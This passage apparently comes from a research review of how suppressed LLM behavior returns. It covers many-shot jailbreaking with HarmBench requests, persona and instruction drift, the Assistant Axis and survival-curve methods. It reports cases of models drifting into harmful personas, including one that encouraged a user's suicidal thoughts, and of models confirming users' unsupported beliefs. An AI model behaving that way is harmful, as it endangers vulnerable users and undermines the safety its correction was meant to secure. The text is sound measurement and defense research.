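The seven public models in the table's last column came from the Gemma and Llama families and had between 1 and 405 billion parameters. The tests used two sets of reasoning questions, three sets of yes/no personality items, and a many-shot set of harmful requests from HarmBench. The Bayesian law's error never exceeded 11% on the personality items. On HarmBench it ranged from 19% for Llama 3.1 8B to 121% for Gemma 2B, meaning the typical error was larger than the average value. None of the laws avoided these large errors on HarmBench, so the support for the Bayesian account on real models comes mostly from yes/no questions.

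Arora and colleagues also compared the fitted parameters of Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The personality items have two values of $P^+$ because the fit treats having the trait and lacking it as separate tasks.

| Questions | $P^+$, base | $P^+$, post-trained | $K$, base | $K$, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 0.61, 0.63 | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.155 | 0.064 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.62, 0.61 | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.160 | 0.067 |
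| Narcissism | 0.62, 0.53 | 1.00, 0.98 | 0.109 | 0.026 |
| HarmBench | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.015 | 0.035 |

They conclude that instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge." The prior probability of unsafe behavior did fall, but the other values in the table changed too. On the personality items, $P^+$ rose to nearly 1, so the post-trained model was better at adopting a bad persona once it had enough examples. On HarmBench, $P^+$ fell by more than half, which looks like partial removal of task knowledge. It could also be a change of style, because the test measured only the probability of one fixed opening phrase, and the post-trained model may comply in other words. The data do support the weaker claim that, on all four sets of questions, post-training did not stop the fitted probability of the unsafe task from eventually approaching 1.

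### Does more training add shots or multiply them?

In the Bayesian account, lowering the prior odds adds a fixed number of shots to the delay before the behavior returns, whereas under a power law with a floor of zero, raising the intercept multiplies that delay. The practical difference is large because a multiplied delay could be longer than any realistic conversation.

A researcher could tell the two apart by recording how many shots it takes to reach each of several probabilities, then training the model further against the behavior and recording the counts again. The table gives these counts for the invented numbers used so far, assuming that bad text always shows the behavior and, for the power law, that $\alpha$ is 0.5.

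| Probability of the behavior | Bayesian, prior odds $10^{-6}$ | Bayesian, prior odds $10^{-12}$ | Power law, $C = 4$ | Power law, $C = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 37 | 3 | 12 |
| 50% | 20 | 40 | 33 | 133 |
| 90% | 23 | 43 | 1,441 | 5,765 |

In the Bayesian columns, the extra training adds 20 shots in every row. In the power law columns, it multiplies every row by four.

The Bayesian account could still explain the nearly straight lines that Anil et al. found on logarithmic axes, although those lines seem to favor multiplication. A pure Bayesian curve would stay nearly flat on those axes and then drop steeply, but Anil et al. averaged their curves over many questions. If each question has its own prior odds and likelihood ratio, many steep drops at different points can average out to a gradual decline. Telling the two accounts apart would require a separate curve for each question,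 measured at several stages of one model's training, with enough shots to reach high probabilities.

The truth may lie in between. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, kept the Bayesian structure but discounted later examples:

$$\log \text{odds} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

$N$ is the number of shots, $b$ stands for the log prior odds, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ is the discount. The term $a\,m$ is the effect of steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector, at strength $m$, to the model's internal activations. In this model, steering changes the prior. Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of shots at which the unwanted persona takes over:

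$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With no discount, doubling $b$ doubles $N^*$, as in the example above, where squaring the prior odds moved the threshold from 20 shots to 40. With $\alpha = 0.5$, doubling $b$ quadruples $N^*$, which would move the threshold from 20 shots to 80. The size of the discount may therefore matter more to a developer than whether the model counts as Bayesian.

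Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of persona questions that models rarely answer in the unwanted way, using 0 to 128 shots and 29 steering strengths. For Llama 3.1 8B, predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, and predicted and observed crossover points had a correlation of 0.97. Results were similar for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, though Qwen's crossover correlation was 0.91. This is good evidence that shifting the log odds by a constant moves the whole curve predictably.

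It is weaker evidence about long contexts. The researchers held out steering strengths, not shot counts, so they didn't test whether a fit to 30 shots predicts what happens at 120. High correlations are also easy to get when many points lie close to 0 or 1. The fit used averages over 100 sampled sequences, which has the same problem as averaging over questions. The linear effect of steering broke down at high strengths, and steering had no clear effect on some models. The changes in $P^+$ on Llama also suggest that post-training may not act like steering.

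### Evidence that in-context learning is not exactly Bayesian

Suppose a model reads 50 coin flips and gives heads a 30% chance. It then writes 25 more flips itself and estimates the chance again. Its own flips contain no new information about the coin, so over many repetitions its average estimate should still be 30%. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and exact Bayesian prediction requires it whenever the order of the data doesn't matter.

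Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran this test on models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. With 25 self-generated flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, though GPT-4 often didn't. With 100 flips, violations were more common. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 failed clearly. In some models, uncertainty also shrank too slowly as data accumulated. They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, at least on their small synthetic problems.

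The test is relevant to the return of corrected behavior because a model reads its own earlier replies during a conversation. If the property held exactly, and the user's messages were neutral and invited the behavior equally throughout, those replies could make the behavior's rate vary more between conversations but couldn't raise its average. A rise in the average per-turn rate under those conditions would be evidence against the Bayesian account.

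Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested a setting closer to ordinary use. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in the context. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. They point out that a settled average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. The violation may occur mostly in the first few replies, though repeatedly giving a one-letter answer is very different from holding a conversation.

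Exact Bayesian predictions also shouldn't depend on the order of the examples, but the predictions of transformers, the type of network behind these models, often do. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) argue that the useful question is how much worse this makes the predictions. After 256 examples, two Qwen 2.5 models lost 0.011 to 0.039 bits per prediction compared with a Bayesian reference, so they gave the next symbol about 1 to 3% less probability on average. Their predictions were also closer to the Bayesian reference than to simple observed frequencies, especially with few examples.

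That is reassuring for common events, but it is weak evidence about corrected behavior, which is rare by definition. A model could misjudge the probability of a one-in-a-million event by a factor of a thousand and its score would barely worsen. Chlon and colleagues also mixed a 1% uniform guess into each prediction before scoring, which would hide such an error completely.

When models deviate from Bayesian predictions, the cause may be their priors more than their updating. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that errors about biased coins came mainly from poor priors, and that observed flips outweighed an explicit instruction about the coin's bias. If that carries over to behavior, enough contrary examples would outweigh a system prompt. The number needed may be large, since the written warning in the 2024 many-shot study still worked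 at 205 shots.

*BayesBench* (2026) showed models one coin flip per turn, for up to 100 turns. Smaller models often kept their predictions too close to 50%, while larger ones often became too confident. After 75 heads in 100 flips, the Bayesian estimate of the chance that the next flip is heads is 74.5%, and an overconfident model's estimate would be well above that. If larger models also overreact to evidence about how they should behave, corrected behavior would return sooner in them than the Bayesian calculation predicts. Bigelow and colleagues did find that Llama 3.1 70B adopted the personas after only a few examples, faster than the smaller models.

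### What a fitted prior reveals about a model

A good fit doesn't show that the model computes anything like Bayes' theorem. As Arora and colleagues acknowledge, their results are compatible with a Bayesian reading, but non-Bayesian formulas fit equally well. The fitted prior summarizes how one model responded to one kind of demonstration in one prompt format. A prior of one in a million doesn't mean that the model will misbehave in one in a million ordinary conversations. The prior also can't be assumed to hold for other behaviors, since examples of one kind of harm don't always bring out another.

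Short tests can't establish removal either. In the two-hypothesis example, if the prior odds are one in $10^{12}$, the probability of the behavior is still only about 0.1% after 30 shots. A test of a few hundred samples would probably not distinguish that behavior from one that training had erased, yet ten more shots would raise its probability to about 50%.

When a behavior comes back after demonstrations, the model may have learned it from them rather than revived it. Bigelow and colleagues also tried a task in which they swapped the meanings of the labels "positive," "neutral" and "negative." No training had suppressed that arbitrary rule, yet the same formula predicted how the model picked it up, with a correlation of 0.96. The shape of the curve therefore can't distinguish revival from new learning. Speed might, since the model needed substantially more shots for the swapped labels than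 for the personas. A cleaner test would give the same demonstrations to a model that had never learned the behavior and count how many more it needed than the corrected model.

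## Persona and instruction drift measured turn by turn

Researchers track a model's behavior from turn to turn to find out whether a correction weakens in ordinary conversation, where nobody plants bad examples. Most of this work concerns personas. A persona can be a character that a system prompt assigns, such as a struggling student, or the default assistant character that post-training produces. Persona drift is a measured departure from that character, and instruction drift is a measured departure from a rule such as "Always reply in French."

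### How to make a drift curve

To measure drift, a researcher can either ask the model the same question at several points in a conversation (a probe) or have a judge or a program score the model's ordinary replies. The researcher takes a baseline measurement before the conversation starts (turn 0), repeats it at later turns, computes how far each result is from the baseline, and averages these differences over many conversations.

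Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, give a simple version for probes. Their software generates conversations between two models, one of which plays a client with an assigned persona. The probes ask about the client's concerns, emotions and motivations. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings point in similar directions. Drift is the cosine distance between two of these vectors:

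$$\text{Drift}^{(t)} = 1 - \cos\left(E(A^{(0)}),\, E(A^{(t)})\right)$$

$A^{(0)}$ is the answer to a probe before the conversation, $A^{(t)}$ is the answer to the same probe after turn $t$, and $E$ is the embedding. The distance is 0 if the two embeddings point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

The area under the drift curve is a single number, which makes two systems easy to compare but hides how drift changed over the conversation. A model whose drift climbs steadily from 0 to 0.20 over 20 turns has an area of 2.0. A model whose drift jumps to 0.10 in the first turn and stays there has almost the same area, although only the first model is still drifting at turn 20.

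Luo and Laban used the measure to compare two ways of showing a model its own conversation. The usual way gives it a transcript with standard role labels. Their alternative labels every message from the model's own point of view, as "self" or "partner." They ran three conversations of up to 20 messages for each of 50 personas. For GPT-4o-mini, relabeling lowered the drift score by 0.024 to 0.042, depending on the probe, though it's hard to say what a difference of 0.04 means for a user. Human annotators also checked some of the conversations. With the usual transcript, they found that one GPT-4o-mini model had slipped into its partner's role in 82% of the conversations they checked. With relabeling, they found no such cases. Some of what looks like a model losing its persona may therefore come from how the software formats the history.

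In the same comparison, an automatic judge model flagged role confusion in 3% to 24% of the relabeled conversations, depending on the pair of models, though the annotators found none. An error rate that high could hide a small drift or create the appearance of one.

Probes keep the question the same at every turn, but they have two weaknesses. First, a model that samples its words at random gives slightly different answers even at turn 0, so a curve needs a noise floor, the distance between two fresh answers to the same probe. (Luo and Laban reduced this problem by turning random sampling off.) Second, a direct question may bring the persona back. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can keep giving answers that fit the persona when asked directly, while their spontaneous behavior stops fitting it.

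### Instruction drift within eight rounds

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an influential early measurement of instruction drift. Two copies of the same model talked to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. One copy played the user, and the other was the agent under test. The 100 system prompts covered languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice responses and facts to remember.

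Each system prompt had its own probe and a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1. For "Always reply in French," the probe was a question about being a tourist in London, and the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French. To measure drift at round 5, for example, Li and colleagues took the conversation up to that round, replaced the user's fifth message with the probe, and had the agent answer it. The probe's answer never entered the real conversation, so the measurement couldn't affect later rounds.

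In 200 conversations between two copies of Llama 2 70B with randomly paired system prompts, one copy acted as the agent and the other as a simulated user. The agent's adherence to its own instruction declined significantly within eight rounds, and it began to follow the simulated user's instruction. When the simulated user was instructed to be joyful, for example, the agent became more joyful too. This looks more like learning from examples than like forgetting, since each of the simulated user's messages adds an example of joyful text to the agent's context.

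Li and colleagues then looked for a cause in attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to weigh earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Each attention head, one of many parallel units in a layer, gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The researchers tracked the share of this weight that went to the system prompt. The share stayed almost flat while the agent wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If a head spread its attention evenly, the share would fall smoothly no matter who wrote the tokens, and a 100-token prompt would get 10% of the weight after 1,000 tokens and 5% after 2,000.

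So simple dilution by length doesn't explain the pattern. But the measurement covers only one attention head in Llama 2 7B, over 12 conversations, while the drift results come from the 70B model. Finding out how much length affects behavior requires a filler control, like the one researchers have used for drift in long coding sessions.

Li and colleagues explain the steps with geometry. In a simplified transformer, the tokens the model writes stay inside the narrow cone of directions that the system prompt's tokens occupy. The user's tokens can point outside the cone and widen it, so the system prompt takes up a smaller share. Li and colleagues also prove that random user tokens eventually widen the cone to fill the whole space. But for a network with Llama 2 70B's 8,192 dimensions, the proof requires more than 32,000 tokens, far more than eight rounds contain. The geometry suggests why user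 messages might matter more than the model's own replies, but it doesn't predict how fast attention falls.

The researchers say these observations establish only that drift and attention decay occur together. They then tested an intervention called split-softmax, which raises the system prompt's share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1, and scales the rest down to match. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20%.

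Split-softmax was compared with two other methods. One repeats the system prompt before user messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. All three reduced the model's accuracy somewhat on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so the fair comparison is at an equal loss of accuracy. Compared that way, split-softmax kept the model as close to its instructions as the other methods did, or closer. Averaged over a conversation, it roughly matched repetition when the loss of accuracy was small, and it didn't use up context as repetition does. Guidance worked very well in the first round and poorly after that.

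This is some evidence that attention to the system prompt matters for compliance. It is weaker evidence that attention decay causes drift, because extra weight on the prompt would probably help whatever the cause of drift was. The results by turn also don't fit the decay hypothesis especially well. Split-softmax did better than repetition early in the conversation, when little attention had decayed, but repetition did better late.

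### The Assistant Axis

Li and colleagues measured drift away from a system prompt. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked whether models also drift from the default character that post-training gives them. They measured this inside the networks of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Lu and colleagues first had each model play 275 roles, from consultant and editor to ghost and leviathan. The model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 replies per role, and the researchers discarded those that a judge model identified as not expressing the role. They recorded the activations, the numbers that the network computes as it writes, for the rest and averaged them into vectors for each role. They did the same for replies in which the model kept its default character. The Assistant Axis is the average vector for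 these default replies minus the average vector for fully played roles. Projecting a reply's activations onto this axis gives a single number, which is high when the model is close to its default character and low when it is far from it.

There is good evidence that the axis means roughly what its name suggests. The direction along which the role vectors differed most was nearly the same as the axis, with the default assistant close to one end. Shifting the activations toward the assistant end made the models less likely to comply when a prompt told them to play a harmful character. Shifting them away from it made the models more willing to claim another identity, and a strong shift often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

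To plot the drift curves, Lu and colleagues had another model play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, therapy-like topics, and the philosophy of AI. The conversations ran for up to 15 turns, and the tested model had no system prompt. They then averaged the projection at each turn. The models drifted slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed in their normal range, while in therapy and philosophy conversations they moved well away from the assistant end. This pattern held for all three tested models and all three models that played the user. The averages at late turns include only the conversations that lasted that long, so part of the movement there could come from a change in which conversations remained.

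Lu and colleagues could predict 53–77% of the variance in the next reply's position on the axis from an embedding of the user's latest message alone. Requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations, edits and practical advice kept the model near its default. It moved away when users disclosed emotional distress, pressed it to reflect on its own nature, demanded descriptions of its inner experience, or asked for a particular literary voice. The same embeddings predicted only 10% of the variance in how far the model moved from one reply to the next.

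Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its earlier position. If that's right, the curve in therapy conversations may fall mainly because users' messages become more personal. A fresh conversation that opened with the turn-15 message might then start almost as far from the default. But the analysis doesn't settle this, because it pools messages from all four subjects. Both messages and replies differ between subjects such as coding and therapy, so the latest message would predict position well even if history also mattered. A better test would send the same message at turn 1 and at turn 15.

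One case study shows that the drift can be reversed. The first message told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, and the projection of its replies moved far from the assistant end. After several requests for ordinary explanations, the projection returned to the normal range. Qwen then refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs, although it had answered the earlier ones in every run.

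### From the axis to harmful replies

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a reply's position on the axis predicts harmful behavior in the next reply. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to create 2,750 opening turns, then paired every opening turn with each of 440 harmful follow-up questions, in separate conversations. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the larger the share of harmful second replies. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for about 15–27% of the variation. First replies near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Among first replies far from that end, the role made a large difference. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far away, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

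These conversations had only two turns, the first of which assigned a role, so they don't show that gradual drift over 15 turns has the same effect. The study's evidence for that comes from individual conversations. In one, Llama 3.3 70B slowly moved away from its default persona as a simulated user grew attached to it, and the model eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

The researchers also tried activation capping, which sets a minimum for the projection and raises any activation that falls below it. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful replies to persona-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. When they replayed the case-study conversations with the same user messages, the capped models responded more safely, for instance by suggesting that the user also talk to other people. Movement along the axis therefore probably contributed to the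 bad replies. However, the evidence comes from a handful of conversations with non-reasoning models that were already behind the frontier.

### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at a limited level. If it kept growing, every correction would fail in a long enough conversation. They compared several models' predictions with GPT-4.1's on the same conversations, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as their predictions separate. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage under fixed rules while the user's requests increasingly conflicted with those rules. In another, models played customers with a goal in simulated retail and airline conversations. In both tasks, the divergence fluctuated but did not steadily rise.

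To estimate the level at which it settles, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t + \text{noise}$$

If $b$ is negative, high divergence tends to fall and low divergence tends to rise, and the change averages zero at $D^* = -a/b$. The paper interprets its negative slopes as evidence of a restoring force that pulls the model back. But pure noise also gives a negative slope. If divergence varied randomly around a constant level, an unusually high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and $b$ would be about −1. The fitted slopes without reminders were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43. One slope with reminders was −2.44, which would mean swings that grow larger every turn.

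The flat curves are better evidence than the fitted lines, but they cover short conversations (eight turns in the rewriting task). The reference model, GPT-4.1, read the same growing conversation, so if it drifted in the same direction as the tested model, the divergence between them would stay flat while both got worse.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) provides another kind of evidence for a limit. Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and embedded every reply. When two copies of the same model talked, the conversations started in a common region of the embedding space and then, whatever the topic, moved toward a region typical of that model, which Ko and Geiping call an attractor. Repeated runs ended in similar places, and so did conversations without assigned sides. They also cite an extreme case that Anthropic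 reported in 2025, in which more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then broke down into symbols.

Ko and Geiping's numerical evidence that the regions are separate is weaker than it looks. Their score divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's endpoints, and they treat any value above 1 as separation. But the distance between endpoints already includes both models' spreads, so the score is above 1 for any pair. Two models whose endpoints had the same distribution would score about 2, and four of the eight models scored below that. The plots and repeated runs still support typical endpoints, but they don't show that the movement has stopped by turn 20.

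Leins and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, four judge models rated the latest segment on 18 symptoms, for a total between 0 and 54. Without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 at the first checkpoint to 7.6 at the seventh and was still falling at the end. It fell by about 8 points between the first two checkpoints and by about 2.4 points per checkpoint after that.

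Part of this decline could come from the subject matter. A student may describe trouble concentrating early on and then move to other topics, and without a fixed probe the judges can only rate what comes up. Leins and colleagues suggest a related reason their result differs from the plateau Dongre and colleagues found: a customer-service conversation keeps returning to the goal, whereas the friend in their own conversations never restated the student's persona.

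The disagreement may also come from the limits of the scales. A symptom score can't fall below zero, and a model that has completely lost its persona can't drift any further. Any curve with such a limit must eventually flatten, so a plateau is reassuring only if it lies well short of the behavior the correction was meant to remove.

### When reminders help

The simplest remedy is to repeat the instruction, and Leins and colleagues tested several ways of doing so across 1,200 conversations. A short reminder told the model to remember its persona, while a full reinjection repeated the whole persona description. Some conversations received these on a fixed schedule, after the second, fourth and sixth checkpoints, and others only when the score had moved more than about 4.3 points from its first value. In a final condition, a separate model wrote a new instruction of two to four sentences about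 the symptoms that had drifted.

| Intervention | First score | Last score | Slowing of decline after checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

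Every intervention helped, but none stopped the drift. Waiting for drift before intervening had no clear advantage over a fixed schedule, and the typical conversation received four or five reminders instead of three. Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder. For a milder version of the persona, the short reminder had no statistically detectable effect.

The 87% figure covers only the period after the second checkpoint. Over the whole conversation, the median decline was 6.9 points with specific instructions and 21.0 without any intervention, a reduction of about two-thirds. The test also favored the instructions, because the model that wrote them was given the scores for the same 18 symptoms that decided the result. It is unknown whether unscored behavior also improved.

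Each reminder helped only briefly. On the fixed schedule, scores fell by about 5 points over intervals without a reminder and hardly changed over intervals with one. The 5-point figure includes the steep early decline, which exaggerates the contrast. The software removed each reminder from the context after one reply, so the experiment didn't measure how long a reminder would work if it stayed there.

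In the customer simulations, Dongre and colleagues restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. The average KL divergence fell by 6–12%, and a judge model's ratings of how well the replies fit the goal rose by 16–27%. The estimated settling level changed less consistently with these reminders, falling from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rising from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B version.

A small pilot looked at behavior closer to what safety training is meant to prevent. *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, ICML 2026) measured how far a model confirmed a simulated user's unsupported beliefs over 12 turns. It ran each of nine user personas under three conditions: regular grounding prompts, a single safety instruction, and no intervention. Judge models rated each of the 27 conversations as a whole on a scale from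 −1 to 4.

Regular grounding lowered the average rating by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). It differed from the single instruction by only 0.03 points (−0.20 to 0.18), so most of the benefit could come from giving the instruction once. But nine personas are too few to rely on, and one rating per conversation can't show whether the single instruction wore off toward the end. The researchers hid the intervention prompts from the judges, but a simple classifier could still guess the condition from the replies' style 56% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, so the judges may have picked up on the same cues.

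### When drift counts as return

A cosine distance measures how far an answer has moved, but not in which direction. Drift is evidence of return only if the model moves toward the behavior that the correction had made rare.

One way to build direction into the score is to ask the uncorrected model the same probe. Let $a_0$ be the embedding of the corrected model's answer at turn 0, $a_t$ its answer at turn $t$, and $u$ the uncorrected model's answer. Then

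$$r(t) = \frac{(a_t - a_0) \cdot (u - a_0)}{\lVert u - a_0 \rVert^2}$$

The value of $r$ is 0 at the start, 1 if the answer has moved the full distance toward the uncorrected one, and negative if it has moved in the opposite direction. It has the same form as the recovery fraction, with positions in place of rates. Suppose $a_0$ is at (0, 0) and $u$ is at (1, 0). Answers at (0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8) are equally far from $a_0$, but $r$ is 0.8 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

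Ko and Geiping used this formula to measure how strongly one debater pulls another, with the partner's typical endpoint as $u$. The average pull ranged from 0.27 for Claude Haiku to 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. Movement off the line between the two endpoints was larger for every model, at 0.73 to 0.89 of the distance between them. Random differences between runs account for some of this movement, but the result still suggests that a plain distance can consist mostly of movement unrelated to the direction of interest.

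Whether drift moves toward a corrected behavior also depends on which correction a study examines. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, if an agent told to speak French slips back into English, it is returning to behavior that the system prompt had suppressed. If the agent takes on its partner's joyful tone, it has also drifted, but no correction had made that tone rare. The movement along the Assistant Axis is away from what post-training produced, so it could be part of a return. Whether it is depends on what the model then does, because the angel and demon personas are equally far from the assistant.

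The same drift can count as return for one correction and as the reverse for another. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with assigned personas gradually lost the persona's knowledge and style and became more like the same models without a persona. The default manner, which the persona instruction was meant to replace, had returned. Over the same conversations, the models' replies became safer because they were drifting toward a default shaped by safety training.

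## Time to first return: hazards and survival curves

Survival analysis uses the turn at which the corrected behavior first returns in each conversation. A drift curve doesn't show this because it averages over many conversations at each turn. Statisticians use survival analysis to study how long patients live or machines run, and it suits conversations because it can account for the many that end before the behavior returns.

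### From hazards to a survival curve

Let $T$ be the turn at which the behavior first returns. The hazard at turn $t$ is the probability of a first return at that turn, among conversations where it has not yet happened:

$$h(t) = P(T = t \mid T \ge t)$$

The survival curve $S(t)$ is the probability that a conversation gets through turn $t$ without a return. To do that it must get through every turn up to $t$, so

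$$S(t) = P(T > t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t} \bigl(1 - h(u)\bigr)$$

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) uses the same two quantities to describe the turn at which a model first abandons a correct answer under pressure.

Suppose a researcher has logs of 100 conversations. A conversation is "at risk" at a turn if it is still going and the corrected behavior has not yet returned.

| Turn | At risk | First returns | Users who then leave | Hazard | Survival |
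|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 15 | 0.05 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 80 | 8 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.855 |
| 3 | 60 | 9 | – | 0.15 | 0.727 |

Each hazard is the number of first returns divided by the number at risk. Subtracting each hazard from 1 and multiplying the results (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85) gives 0.727, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival after three turns. The estimated chance of a return within three turns is therefore 27.3%.

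Dividing the 22 returns by the 100 conversations gives 22%, which is too low because it treats the 27 conversations that ended early as if they would never have shown a return. Leaving those 27 out gives 22/73, or 30.1%, which is too high because it discards conversations that had gone one or two turns without a return. The Kaplan–Meier method counts each of these conversations until it ends, then assumes that it would have gone on like the rest. On that assumption, about 3.5 of the 15 conversations that ended after turn 1 and 1.8 of the 12 that ended after turn 2 would have shown a return by turn 3. Adding these to the 22 observed returns gives 27.3 out of 100, or 27.3%.

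The 22% is still correct as the share of conversations in actual use that show a return within three turns, which is what a company would want to know when counting affected users. For comparing two corrections, a researcher would want the 27.3%, because the 22% would make a model look safer if its users got bored and left early.

With only 100 conversations, the 95% confidence interval around 27.3% runs from about 17% to 37%, which is too wide to distinguish the three estimates. A larger sample would narrow the interval but would not remove the error in the two shortcuts.

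Two numbers can summarize the curve. The median is the first turn at which survival is 50% or lower. This example has no median because survival is still 72.7% when the data end, and a correction that works well will often have no median either. The restricted mean is the average time without a return up to a fixed limit. For discrete turns it is the sum of the survival values, here 0.950 + 0.855 + 0.727 = 2.53 clean turns out of three. *Reduction techniques for survival analysis* (Piller, Orsini and colleagues, 2026) notes that the restricted mean is increasingly popular in clinical trials, where it gives a meaningful comparison even if a treatment's effect on the hazard changes over time.

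### Flat, rising and falling hazards

If the hazard is flat, the behavior is equally likely to return at each turn, no matter how long the conversation has run. The model from the first section, with a 1% chance of return at every turn, is an example.

A rising hazard could mean that the correction weakens as the conversation continues, that users' messages become more likely to prompt the corrected behavior, or that a longer context makes the model less reliable. The model's own bad replies can't explain the rise by acting as demonstrations, because there are none before the first return.

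A falling hazard could mean that the conversation settles into a harmless pattern. Real models may also combine these shapes. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) found nearly flat hazards in some models, an early spike in others, and two separate peaks in a third group.

### How a mixture imitates a falling hazard

The hazard measured across a pool of conversations can fall from turn to turn even when each conversation's own hazard stays constant. Suppose half of all conversations are fragile, with a hazard of 0.20 at every turn, and half are robust, with a hazard of 0.02 at every turn. The researcher can't tell which is which and pools them.

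| Turn | Fragile share of those at risk | Pooled hazard | Survival after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.110 | 89.0% |
| 5 | 31% | 0.075 | 61.6% |
| 10 | 14% | 0.045 | 46.2% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.024 | 34.0% |

The fragile conversations leave the risk group first, so the ones that remain are mostly robust, and the pooled hazard falls by more than half in ten turns.

*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives the same explanation for relapse in people. The longer former smokers, former drinkers and released prisoners have gone without relapsing, the lower their relapse rate. This pattern would appear even if each person's risk stayed constant over time, as long as some people had a higher risk than others.

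In the mixture, the corrected behavior is less likely to return in a conversation that has gone ten turns without it than in a new one, because the older conversation is probably one of the robust ones. But a developer would not reduce the risk by adding ten harmless turns to the start of every conversation, since the added turns would not make any conversation more robust.

Mixing can only pull the pooled hazard down, because the highest-risk cases leave the pool first. This can hide a rise within conversations. Vaupel and Yashin show that if one group's hazard climbs steadily and another group is immune, the pooled hazard can climb and then fall. A rising pooled hazard is therefore better evidence of change within conversations than a falling one, as long as conversations that end early are like those that continue.

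### Many unequal cases can produce a power law

When conversations have more than two levels of risk, their combined survival curve can have a simple shape that no single conversation's curve has. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analyzed this for repeated attempts at the same problem in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $k$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks exponentially in $k$. Earlier studies had nevertheless found that results averaged over many problems followed a power law in $k$.

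Schaeffer and colleagues used existing data on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. For every problem or request, the chance that all $k$ attempts had failed fell exponentially with $k$, as the formula predicts. The power law came from averaging over cases with very different values of $p$. They prove that this average follows $k^{-b}$ for large $k$ if the density of $p$ near zero behaves like $p^{b-1}$, and that under mild conditions a power law also requires this. Cases with a tiny $p$ determine the shape of the average curve because they are the only ones left after many attempts.

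For conversations, read $k$ as the number of turns and success as the first return. The simplest example has per-turn risks spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging $(1-p)^t$ over that range gives

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{t+1}, \qquad h(t) = \frac{1}{t+1}$$

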